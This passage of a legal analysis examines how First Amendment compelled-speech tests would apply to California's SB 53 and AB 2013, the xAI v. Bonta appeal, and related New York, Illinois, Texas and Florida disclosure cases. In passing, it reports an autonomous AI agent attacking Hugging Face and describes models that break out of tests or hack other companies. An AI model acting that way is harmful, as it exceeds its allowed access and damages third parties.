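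None of SB 53's 16 legislative findings cites a measurement of whether publishing a framework changed what a developer did. A study like those on emissions reporting in the climate case might examine whether developers ran more tests, hired more outside evaluators or delayed more releases once they had to publish. California could also use research on older disclosure rules, such as those on toxic chemical releases or restaurant hygiene grades. But those rules produce short, standardized results that anyone can compare, whereas each developer writes its own safety framework, mostly in prose.

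The state's answer satisfies Zauderer. It might satisfy intermediate scrutiny if California supported it with testimony from people who use the reports. It would probably fail strict scrutiny because the state has alternatives.

### Buyers, investors and the problem of mere curiosity

California could also argue that the reports help people who do business with developers. A hospital choosing an AI agent for its computer network has reason to ask whether the model has ever broken out of a test. An investor does too, because a developer whose agents hack other companies may face lawsuits and lose customers. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit accepted investors' need for information as a substantial interest.

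But investors hardly figure in SB 53. The legislature mentioned consumers, competition, accountability and public trust, and it excluded a fall in a company's share price from the damage that counts toward a catastrophic risk. California could still assert the investor interest, but the argument would look borrowed from the climate case. Testimony from business customers would help more, especially if some had rejected a model or restricted its use because of a safety report.

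The public's wish to know isn't enough to justify compelling a company to speak. The leading case is *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), in which the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Vermont didn't claim that the milk was unsafe. It relied mainly on consumers' interest in knowing, and the court held that "consumer curiosity" alone couldn't justify compelling even an accurate statement. The same court later upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury, explaining that *Amestoy* applied only where the state had no interest beyond satisfying consumer curiosity.

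If satisfying curiosity counted as a substantial interest, the requirement to show one would mean nothing, because every disclosure gives people information that somebody wants. Brett Kavanaugh made essentially this point as an appeals judge in the meat-label case, four years before he joined the Supreme Court. *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Randolph*, the Chamber's opening brief in the climate appeal, likewise argued that merely providing information isn't a substantial interest.

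In defending its AI laws, California runs some risk of repeating Vermont's mistake. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that in July 2026 the state defended its training-data law by claiming "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public. For SB 53, the state would do better to explain how readers are supposed to use the information.

Public trust is also a weak interest on its own. The Office of Governor Newsom presented the law as building trust while encouraging innovation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). An honest report may show that a model deserves less trust, and a court could reasonably doubt that a state may compel speech to improve an industry's reputation. California has a better case if it argues that the reports help people decide how much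 to trust a developer.

### Checking what developers claim

The state has a reason beyond curiosity to require publication, because developers run tests that nobody else sees. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not identify where the agent came from. The public learned the source about a week later, when OpenAI disclosed it. Similarly, a developer may be the only one who knows that a model failed a safety test or that no outsider took part in the testing.

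SB 53's reports would let outside researchers compare companies' methods and notice when a company drops a promise. The legislature found that existing reports weren't consistent or sufficient and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting." Outside checking is probably the best reason for making the reports public, because researchers couldn't do it if the filings were confidential.

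The law only partly achieves the goal stated in that finding. According to the committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, so one developer can report a pass rate for its biological tests while another offers only general assurances. Neither has to give researchers the test questions or access to the model. Outsiders can check whether a company's account is complete and consistent, but often not whether it is true. A challenger could therefore argue that the law doesn't directly advance the state's interest. California would answer that leaving the wording to developers burdens their speech less, and that the law separately penalizes materially false statements.

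The state's separate interest in correcting misleading safety claims currently has less support. The legislature complained that developers' reports were uneven but didn't find that developers had misled their customers. A judgment against OpenAI in the attorney general's suit would help, but after the climate ruling an allegation alone won't help much. Challengers can also point to SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which lets the state punish a false claim without making every developer publish a report. California could reply that a false claim about a test is hard to catch when the company hasn't published the result.

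### What the duties cost

Some of the burden is financial, since a developer has to pay people to write the documents, have lawyers review them and keep them up to date. SB 53's revenue threshold makes it hard for large developers to argue that these costs are crushing. If a company at the $500 million threshold spent a hypothetical $5 million a year on compliance, that would be 1% of its revenue. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be 0.2%, but the act doesn't explain how to count violations, and several could add up.

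Much of the cost of a safety report is the testing, and SB 53's transparency report covers only assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. A challenger should therefore not count the whole testing budget as a cost of speaking. The incident form is short and covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

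SB 53 also sets no minimum length. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long. A developer could probably comply with a much shorter document, and one that already publishes a long system card can add any missing items to it.

Compliance costs matter more when a company asks for a preliminary injunction, because a company that wins its case usually can't recover them from the state. States are generally immune from suits for damages in federal court. In the climate case, the challengers told the Ninth Circuit that their members were incurring "unrecoverable compliance costs," according to the Climate Litigation Database.

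The burden that matters under the First Amendment, though, is the burden on speech. The pregnancy centers' notice would have taken up much of their own advertisements. A developer that publishes a report on its website can keep its marketing unchanged and add whatever explanation it likes. A more serious concern is that companies might say less. Lawyers may cut a candid paragraph about a model's dangers for fear that the state will call it misleading, or discourage a test because the company would have to summarize an embarrassing result. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the first risk but not the second.

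Safety reports can also expose valuable or dangerous information. A detailed account of how a company detects misuse could help a competitor copy the system or an attacker avoid it. In the Oregon drug-price case, manufacturers raised a related trade-secret complaint under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The California legislature exempted incident reports and internal-risk summaries from the public records law because publishing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

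SB 53's redaction rule greatly reduces this burden for the public documents by letting a developer remove trade secrets and security details without first getting the state's permission. But heavy redaction weakens the state's case, because a challenger will ask what readers learn if a company may black out the tests, the results and the safeguards. The required explanation of each redaction helps the state, since a reader at least knows that the company withheld, for example, a cybersecurity result and why. The rule doesn't let a company hide a result merely because it is embarrassing.

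### Why voluntary publication cuts both ways

The large developers were already publishing similar documents when California passed SB 53, so the law adds little to their burden. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the committee analysis, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it. Anthropic's support doesn't waive another company's rights, but it is useful evidence that a developer can comply without much difficulty.

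A challenger can use the same facts to argue that the law is unnecessary. If companies publish frameworks and system cards voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own agents' break-ins, California may not need to compel disclosure. The law's benefit shrinks along with its burden, because readers gain little when it requires companies to publish what they would have published anyway.

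California replies that voluntary reports are uneven and that a company can stop publishing them whenever the news is bad. Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* reports that the state made a similar argument about climate risk, saying that most companies already disclosed something but in inconsistent and unverifiable ways. That argument didn't save SB 261, because the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead, and this counted against the law under strict scrutiny. The reply is much stronger under intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose.

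To make the reply convincing, California should document the gaps. It could compare the major developers' reports from before January 2026 and list which companies omitted their test results, released a model before its safety report, or didn't say whether outsiders had taken part. Later reports are less useful because it is hard to tell which parts a company would have published without the law.

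The comparison would also show which companies the law matters most for. A developer that had published nothing would face the largest new burden, but readers of its disclosures would also gain the most.

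## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

*xAI v. Bonta* appears to be the first case in which a court has applied these tests to a law that makes AI developers describe how they built their models. The law, California's AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, but a federal trial judge refused in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

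Training data is a less contentious subject than catastrophic risk, because a developer can describe its datasets without forecasting a disaster or judging how much danger is acceptable. If the courts strike down even these summaries as compelled speech, SB 53's risk reports will be very hard to defend. A win for California would help SB 53 less, because SB 53's most important duties require more judgment.

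### What the law requires and what xAI published

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and developers have had to comply since January 1, 2026. The law covers free and paid generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if Californians can use them and the developer released or substantially modified them after the start of 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no size threshold, so a small startup has the same duty as xAI.

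The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range will do), and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the data, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data (data generated for training rather than collected from the world). Finally, it must explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified them.

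A hypothetical summary might read: "We trained on 10 to 20 trillion words from public websites, collected between 2019 and 2025. Some of the text is under copyright. We removed duplicates and spam to make the model's answers more reliable." The law doesn't say whether the developer must also name the websites.

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and national security or defense systems available only to a federal entity. The law sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

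xAI published a disclosure on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. In a footnote to xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company called this a precaution and said the disclosure revealed no trade secrets. The document's title is *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which closely matches SB 53's term for a safety framework. xAI therefore seems to have answered both laws in one document while suing over only one of them.

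xAI's disclosure names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI's disclosure is similarly general, and Sokhansanj noted in January that Anthropic had also posted one. Neither company had sued.

How much xAI could lose depends on whether California will accept a disclosure this general, and xAI says there is a material risk that the state won't. Its motion gives the example of a developer training a model on legal documents. Most developers would use the courts' own websites, but one that also found a less obvious source might get a better model, and rivals would copy that developer if they learned what the source was. This harm is plausible if the developer has to name the source, but much less so if it can just say "public internet data." The state had not settled this question before the judge ruled. On March 3, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC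 v. Rob Bonta* (2026), xAI complained that California's response to a court order had not properly disclosed whether the state planned any enforcement action.

### Judge Bernal's First Amendment ruling

xAI filed its complaint on December 29, 2025, in the federal trial court for the Central District of California and asked for a preliminary injunction on January 16. Judge Jesus Bernal held a hearing on February 23 and denied the request on March 4.

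AB 2013 dictates what developers publish, so it would face strict scrutiny unless the summaries were commercial speech. Bernal first addressed that question, relying on the Ninth Circuit's looser definition of commercial speech. He reasoned that the summaries met it because people could use them to choose among AI models and to decide whether to rely on a model's output.

xAI also claimed that the law discriminated against its viewpoint. In its account, California wanted to expose data it considered biased and so put indirect pressure on developers to change what their models say. The company quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal answered that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the text of the law. Nothing in the statute, he wrote, suggested a plan to censor models because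 of their training data. He accepted that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically slanted, but said that consumers were entitled to do so.

Bernal was right about the phrase, but xAI could also rely on an analysis prepared for the state senate, which described the bill as helping to "identify and mitigate biases." The better answer to xAI is that bias in training data is often not political. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which supports California in the appeal, gives the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would predict weekend traffic poorly. The twelve topics also don't include bias, so developers don't have to say whether their data is biased.

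Bernal applied the same distinction to *X Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and similar content. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, he found those reports easy to distinguish from AB 2013's disclosures. As an example of an ordinary use for AB 2013, he gave a consumer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data, and he wrote that there was nothing political about wanting to know that.

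Bernal said he might be inclined to find that the summaries met the requirements of the Zauderer test, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead because the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. This is the weakest step in the ruling, because the Ninth Circuit had already held, in its case about cell phone warnings, that Zauderer isn't limited to preventing deception, and that decision bound Bernal. He also wrote that xAI had proposed Zauderer as the right standard, but xAI's motion asked for strict scrutiny.

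On California's interest in transparency, xAI argued that consumers care about how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he acknowledged that curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and that evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use or that the law is broader than necessary.

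The judge concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, because the record was too limited to support a stronger conclusion. This was partly because xAI's own evidence consisted of what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026).

xAI's other two claims failed for similar reasons. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and Sokhansanj suggests that xAI's claim may be stronger for models it released before California passed the law. But Bernal found that xAI hadn't shown that compliance would reveal any trade secret. xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't define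 "dataset" or say how detailed a high-level summary has to be. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint, and he thought the list of twelve topics made the duty clear enough for now.

### The arguments on appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court. The duty to publish remains in force. In its opening brief in May, the company called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom," according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

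xAI's main argument is that the summaries aren't commercial speech because they don't propose a transaction and it has no economic motive to publish them. It also tries to distinguish *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price reports. Oregon's manufacturers report to a state agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public themselves. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that Oregon's agency publishes the reports, so the information reaches the public either way. The difference would matter if California were relying on the passage in *Stolfi* that favored a lenient rule for reports to the government. It matters much less to the question of whether information about a product is commercial speech.

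In a related brief to the Supreme Court, xAI argued that the Ninth Circuit would surely have applied strict scrutiny if Oregon had forbidden drug companies to explain their prices to the public. A law that forces them to explain, the company wrote, should therefore face the same test. But in *Zauderer* the Supreme Court refused to treat forced and forbidden speech alike for facts in advertising, so xAI has to persuade judges that the case's reasoning applies only to advertising.

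xAI's attack on California's evidence is stronger. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that consumer curiosity was the only interest the state had asserted, and that Bernal recognized curiosity isn't enough but still refused the injunction, speculating that California might someday prove something better. California disputes that its interest amounts to curiosity. But the state is supposed to justify a burden on speech even at this early stage, so gaps in its evidence should count against it. Bernal came close to counting them against xAI when he wrote that the value of the summaries "remains to be seen."

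In its July 15 response, California said the summaries contain factual information that helps consumers choose among models. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state calling this "classic commercial speech." The state wants the court to apply the lenient test that Bernal declined to use. It also argues that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has never identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

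These two parts of California's case are in tension. A summary that mentions only "public internet data" reveals no secrets but is of little use to a buyer. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also make xAI's complaint about its rivals more plausible. In its September reply brief, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. That is consistent with its claim that the summaries are useless to consumers, because a rival's engineers can use hints that an ordinary customer can't.

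Two outside briefs filed on July 22 are meant to fill the gap in the state's evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, describes business customers with practical reasons to ask about training data. A financial adviser, for instance, may need to know whether a tool used to pick investments was trained on confidential market information. A company in a regulated industry may worry about liability under copyright or health-privacy law. These are better examples than the general consumer Bernal had in mind, though a very general summary wouldn't settle either question. The brief also claims interests beyond those of buyers, including preventing developers from training on images of child sexual abuse.

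The group adds that xAI has dropped its earlier argument that the summaries are nonfactual and controversial. If so, the choice of test may decide the appeal. If the panel agreed that the summaries are commercial speech and that Zauderer covers more than misleading advertising, xAI would have little left to argue except the burden of publishing them.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also accuse xAI of inconsistency for comparing training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets but resisting the comparison with an ingredient label. The criticism is only partly fair. A soft drink company can list its ingredients without revealing its recipe, but a list of training data would reveal xAI's secret if, as xAI says, the secret is its choice of data.

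The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes the other brief, in which the institute argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems and that transparency laws help people decide as citizens as well as consumers. The institute favors a relaxed test and sees no undue burden on xAI. The argument about citizens would help more in defending SB 53, whose reports are meant to inform the public about dangers to everyone. But it fits awkwardly with the commercial-speech cases, in which the relaxed test depends on the listener being a possible customer or investor.

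One of xAI's arguments could also help California defend SB 53. In asking for the injunction, xAI said that consumers want to know how models perform and that it publishes test results, including results of tests for political bias. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize test results, not the contents of their datasets. xAI was talking about the everyday tasks that customers give a model, so its concession doesn't cover bioweapons tests. Still, the concession would make it harder for xAI to say that safety test results are useless to the people who rely on its models.

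### The oral argument and the effect of *Sanchez*

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal in Pasadena. Popular AI, citing Reuters, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question raises xAI's objection that the reasoning in *Stolfi* has no limit. One question is poor evidence of how a judge will vote, because judges often test how far a ruling would go by pressing the side they expect to support.

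The Ninth Circuit had given a partial answer nine days earlier in *Sanchez*, when it let California require companies to report their own emissions but not climate risk or other people's emissions. One three-judge panel can't overrule another, so the panel in xAI's case must follow *Sanchez* unless a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court displaces it.

*Sanchez* makes xAI's broadest argument very hard to accept. The court treated emissions reports as commercial speech, even though they propose no transaction and companies have to file them whether or not they are advertising anything. AB 2013's summaries are more closely linked to a sale, because they describe a product that people are deciding whether to use, while the emissions reports were relevant mainly to investors.

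Most of the twelve topics also resemble the emissions figures that survived. A developer knows when it collected its data, whether it paid for any of it and whether it used synthetic data. The copyright topic is more like the reports on suppliers' emissions, because a company that has copied billions of web pages can't check who owns each one. But under AB 2013 developers need to disclose only whether their datasets include any protected material, and large collections of web pages almost certainly do. The two topics that require developers to give reasons are the most vulnerable to challenge. California can rely on *Stolfi*, which treated a company's reasons for its own decisions as facts, and an explanation of why a developer deleted duplicate files seems to involve little ideology.

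The decision helps xAI somewhat on evidence. In *Sanchez*, California had studies to support its emissions reports, whereas Bernal had little evidence of how anyone uses training-data summaries. xAI can argue that *Sanchez* requires more than common sense about what consumers might find useful. The state can answer that the court also accepted an interest in informing investors, and that a summary of training data plainly informs people about training data. That answer is a bit too easy, because it would justify any disclosure, and it raises Forrest's question again.

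After *Sanchez*, California can give a good reply to that question by arguing that it may require companies to disclose facts about their own products and operations, but not to make value-laden judgments or report on other people's conduct. AB 2013 stays within that limit, but SB 53's framework and risk summaries might not, so the limit that would best protect the training-data law could later be used against the safety law. The attorney general, who defends both statutes, has reason to describe the limit carefully, for instance by stressing that a company's completed tests and past decisions are facts.

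### What a ruling would mean for safety laws

*Sanchez* and the thin record make a narrow win for California the most likely result. The panel could hold that the summaries are commercial speech and that Bernal reasonably found xAI's evidence insufficient, without choosing between intermediate scrutiny and *Zauderer*. Such a ruling would confirm that AI developers aren't exempt from the ordinary rules on product disclosures, but it would offer little guidance on risk assessments. It also wouldn't end the lawsuit, because xAI could return to Bernal with better evidence.

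California could win more broadly if the panel held that *Zauderer* applies to factual disclosures about any AI product, whether or not they correct an advertisement. The state could then use less evidence to defend much of SB 53's transparency report, including the release date, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and perhaps the test results. A developer would still cite *Sanchez* to argue that its safety framework contains judgments about contested risks.

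xAI might win narrowly on the evidence if the panel agreed that the summaries are commercial speech but found that California had shown no purpose for them beyond satisfying curiosity. The panel could also send the case back to Bernal, since a "distinct possibility" of winning sounds close to the "serious questions" that the Ninth Circuit sometimes accepts instead of a likelihood of success. SB 53 would not necessarily fail for the same reason as AB 2013, because its purpose is better documented. But a state would have to gather its evidence before the first request for an injunction, because it could no longer expect a judge to wait for it.

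xAI could also win on trade secrets or vagueness. Transformer reports that either ruling would probably threaten other AI transparency laws less than a First Amendment ruling would. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and AB 2013 has no such clause. The First Amendment and trade-secret claims are also limited to the law's application to xAI, as Bernal noted about part of the case, so an injunction on those grounds might protect only xAI, although the reasoning would guide later cases.

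Supporters of AI regulation worry about a ruling that strict scrutiny applies whenever a law makes a company publish something outside an advertisement or a sales offer. Such a ruling would probably make most of SB 53's publication requirements unenforceable. It would affect New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 less directly, since federal courts in those states don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer in July that he expected the courts to lean toward California. He is on California's side, but *Sanchez* has since made his forecast more credible. To adopt xAI's broad rule, a panel would have to explain away both *Stolfi* and *Sanchez*, so xAI has a more realistic chance of winning that rule at the Supreme Court, which is still considering whether to hear the Oregon case.

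## Technology disclosure cases in other federal courts

An appeal over New York's RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit, and one over Illinois's SB 315 would go to the Seventh. Neither court has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the Second Circuit could uphold a disclosure duty in New York even if the Ninth struck down an almost identically worded one in California.

### New York's law on policies about hateful content

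In May 2022, a gunman who had found inspiration on extremist websites killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo and livestreamed the attack. New York responded with the Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social media networks to give users a way to report "hateful conduct" and to publish a policy on how they handle those reports. The law defines the term as using a network to vilify, humiliate or incite violence against a group because of race, religion, sex or a similar characteristic. A network that knowingly violates the law can be fined up to $1,000 a day.

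Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose blog has a comment section, challenged the law with the platforms Rumble and Locals. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in February 2023. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit majority instead thought the law's constitutionality depended on what it required a network to write.

The majority would apply the *Zauderer* test and uphold the requirement if a network could publish whatever policy it had, in its own terms. Such a policy tells users what to expect from the service, and the court reasoned that the policy's existence is an uncontroversial fact even though its content might be controversial. If the network instead had to address "hateful conduct" as the state defined it, the requirement would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because the network would have to build its policy around the state's view of which speech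 is hateful. The court compared the requirement, read this way, to the California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which reading of the Hateful Conduct Law was correct. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026) explains that in June 2026 the court chose the lenient reading by 4–3, under which a network can comply by announcing that it never removes anything. The dissenters complained that the majority had effectively deleted "hateful conduct" from the law. The case then returned to the Second Circuit, which ordered more briefing. Mann and Polster expect the Second Circuit to lift the injunction.

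This decision gives New York only limited help in defending the RAISE Act, because the majority approved of a duty with no requirements about a policy's scope or content. The RAISE Act lists the subjects a safety framework must cover, so a developer can't comply by writing that it has no plans to assess catastrophic risk. New York's best answer is that the term "hateful conduct" was a problem because it labeled lawful speech as objectionable, and that asking how a company protects its model weights doesn't do this.

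The court also doubted the state's safety rationale, calling the link between publishing a policy and preventing another mass shooting "tenuous at best," partly because the law didn't require any network to adopt a policy against threats. A challenger will argue that the link between publishing a safety framework and preventing a catastrophe is also tenuous. New York can answer that the RAISE Act, like SB 53, makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish.

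That answer carries its own risk, because the RAISE Act lets the state penalize departures from a published framework. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented in *Volokh* partly because he thought the attorney general could punish a network for departing from its published policy. The majority replied that the statute gave the attorney general no authority to penalize a network for how it responded to a complaint, but it didn't defend the power Jacobs described. That reply wouldn't be available under the RAISE Act. The threat to speech is smaller, though, because skipping a promised security test is not an editorial decision about what people may post.

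### X's challenge to New York's reporting law

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act resembles the California law that X successfully challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It requires large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general on how they moderate the same five kinds of content as the California law, including hate speech. X sued over the New York law in June 2025.

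Judge John Cronan dismissed X's suit on August 26, 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026), he wrote that the law requires companies only "to speak truthfully about their offerings." Stempel (2026) reports that Cronan rejected X's argument that the law used lawsuits and large fines to force the company to disclose highly sensitive and controversial speech.

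Two courts have reached opposite results on very similar laws. The Ninth Circuit thought that a company reporting on its treatment of hate speech was implicitly giving an opinion about hate speech, while Judge Cronan thought the company was describing its service. Cronan's view would support the RAISE Act, since a risk assessment also describes the developer's product and practices.

His ruling is not a secure precedent, however, because a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges and the Second Circuit had discussed *X Corp. v. Bonta* with apparent approval a year earlier. If X appeals, New York will have to explain why categories chosen by the state don't invalidate this law when they would have invalidated the one in *Volokh*. It could argue that the law lets a company report that its terms don't define hate speech, but California made much the same argument about AB 587 and lost.

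### The Second Circuit's record on product facts

The Second Circuit has a long record of upholding laws that require factual disclosures about products. Besides the mercury labels discussed earlier, it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus, in *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009). The restaurants said the rule was controversial because they didn't want to tell customers that calories mattered more than other nutrients. The court answered that they remained free to post information about other nutrients. An AI developer that thinks a state has overemphasized biological weapons could expect a court to answer that it remains free to discuss other risks.

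The court applied the Zauderer test again in *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025), which involved a Christian pregnancy center and other employers that oppose abortion. New York required employee handbooks to describe workers' legal protection from discrimination over their reproductive decisions. The policy behind that protection is controversial, but the court held that the existence and contents of a law are not. On this reasoning, a dispute about whether AI regulation is wise shouldn't make a required description of a safety test controversial.

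The court has also presumed that failing to tell consumers something material misleads them. New York therefore might not have to prove that developers' advertising deceives anyone, but it would still have to show that the omitted information matters to consumers.

Two decisions from 2014 limited the disclosures that governments can require. In *Safelite v. Jepsen*, the court blocked a Connecticut law that barred a company handling car-glass insurance claims from recommending its own repair business unless it also named a competitor. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the required statement wasn't about the company's own service. In *Evergreen Association v. City of New York*, the court struck down a rule requiring pregnancy centers to say whether they provided abortions or referrals for them, but upheld a requirement to disclose whether they had a licensed medical provider on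 staff.

### The Seventh Circuit and stickers on video games

The Seventh Circuit's leading case is less favorable to the state. Illinois had required retailers to put a four-square-inch "18" sticker on any video game that met the state's definition of sexually explicit, and to post signs and hand out brochures about the industry's own rating system.

In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to the sticker Illinois required on sexually explicit video games. It contrasted the sticker with a label identifying a chemical in a product, because deciding whether a game is sexually explicit takes judgment and a retailer might define the term differently from the state. The sticker then failed strict scrutiny, partly because Illinois couldn't explain why it had to be so large. The signs and brochures required of retailers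 also failed, because they implied that the industry's ratings were the right way to judge a game and the state could have run its own educational campaign.

The ruling on the signs is a problem for the audit duty in SB 315. Illinois will require large developers to publish an outside auditor's findings, just as it once required shops to promote someone else's ratings. A developer that disagrees with the auditor could object to having to post the criticism on its own website.

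Illinois has a reasonable reply, since the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, whereas the game ratings were judgments about the content of creative works. The developer could also post a rebuttal. The hardest findings to defend would be an auditor's opinions about the quality of the company's internal controls. A finding that the company skipped a test is more like a chemical label than those opinions are.

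The Seventh Circuit was more receptive to a factual notice in *Doe v. Rokita* (2022), which let Indiana require abortion providers to tell patients about the options for disposing of fetal remains. But the case offers Illinois only modest support because states have long regulated what doctors tell patients about a procedure.

### How the Texas and Florida cases split the appeals courts

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing conservative posts. The litigation over those laws is mostly about content moderation, which the Supreme Court treated as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). But both laws also compel disclosures, and two appeals courts applied the same lenient test to the disclosure requirements and reached different results.

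Florida requires platforms to publish their moderation standards, tell users when the rules change, and let users see how many people viewed their posts. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit held that these duties were probably valid under Zauderer. It blocked a further duty to give each affected user a detailed explanation whenever the platform removed or restricted a post. YouTube alone had taken down more than a billion comments in a single quarter, and a platform that explained a removal badly could face large statutory damages. The court considered the explanation duty unduly burdensome and feared that platforms would moderate less to avoid the risk.

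Texas requires platforms to publish an acceptable use policy, report enforcement statistics twice a year, explain removals to users and hear their appeals. In September 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld all of these requirements under Zauderer. The platforms warned that the workload would be impossible, but the court thought this problem was hypothetical because the platforms already offered explanations and appeals for much of what they removed.

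The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning about burden is more convincing for a duty that applies a billion times. The disagreement matters less for AI safety laws, because a developer publishes one framework, plus a report for each new or substantially modified model. Even the Eleventh Circuit allowed duties of roughly that size.

*Moody* set aside both appeals court rulings, so neither is binding precedent. Of the laws' disclosure duties, the justices had agreed to review only the duty to explain individual removals, not the general ones. Citing *Zauderer*, they told the lower courts to ask whether the explanations "unduly burden expression" on each service the laws cover. The citation suggests that *Zauderer*'s lenient test can apply outside advertising, though the Court didn't say so directly. The Fifth Circuit returned the Texas case to the trial court in November 2024.

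In Florida, both sides have followed the injunction as the Eleventh Circuit narrowed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). The injunction therefore still blocks the duty to explain every removal, but not the state's general disclosure duties. Judge Robert Hinkle wrote that the provisions the Eleventh Circuit rejected are unconstitutional in a substantial number of situations, but that the evidence did not yet justify striking them down entirely, so he sent the case to trial. Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, reported that Hinkle would hear the case without a jury in September.

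Hinkle's order also addressed Florida's requirement that platforms apply their own standards consistently, which he thought was probably too vague. He objected that a platform could face severe penalties if a jury later decided it had applied its rules differently on two occasions. A developer accused of violating its own safety framework might make the same argument, especially if the framework used loose phrases such as "appropriate safeguards." However, the developer would have chosen those phrases itself and could fix the problem by writing more precisely.

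### Compelled ratings of school library books

The Fifth Circuit was much less tolerant of a 2023 Texas law that made vendors rate the books they sold to public schools as "sexually explicit," "sexually relevant" or neither. Vendors had to weigh several factors in context, including whether a reasonable person would find that the material was intended to shock or titillate. The state's education agency could overrule a rating, and a vendor that didn't accept the correction couldn't sell to public schools. One Houston bookshop estimated that rating its books would cost at least $4 million, about four times its annual sales.

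Texas required booksellers to rate the sexual content of books they sold to public schools, and it compared the ratings to nutrition labels. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison because the ratings, unlike calorie counts, depend on community standards. It held that the ratings were neither factual nor uncontroversial and upheld a preliminary injunction barring the state's education commissioner from enforcing the law. A trial judge made the injunction permanent in October 2025.

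None of the three AI safety laws imposes an equivalent duty, since developers set their own risk thresholds and the state doesn't correct their conclusions. The case would become a serious obstacle if a state made developers grade each model on an official danger scale, or if New York's new AI office used its power to add reporting requirements to demand such grades.

### Health warnings on social media

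Several states now want platforms to warn users that social media may harm their mental health. Of the disclosures in this group, these warnings are the most similar to the cancer warnings the Ninth Circuit blocked.

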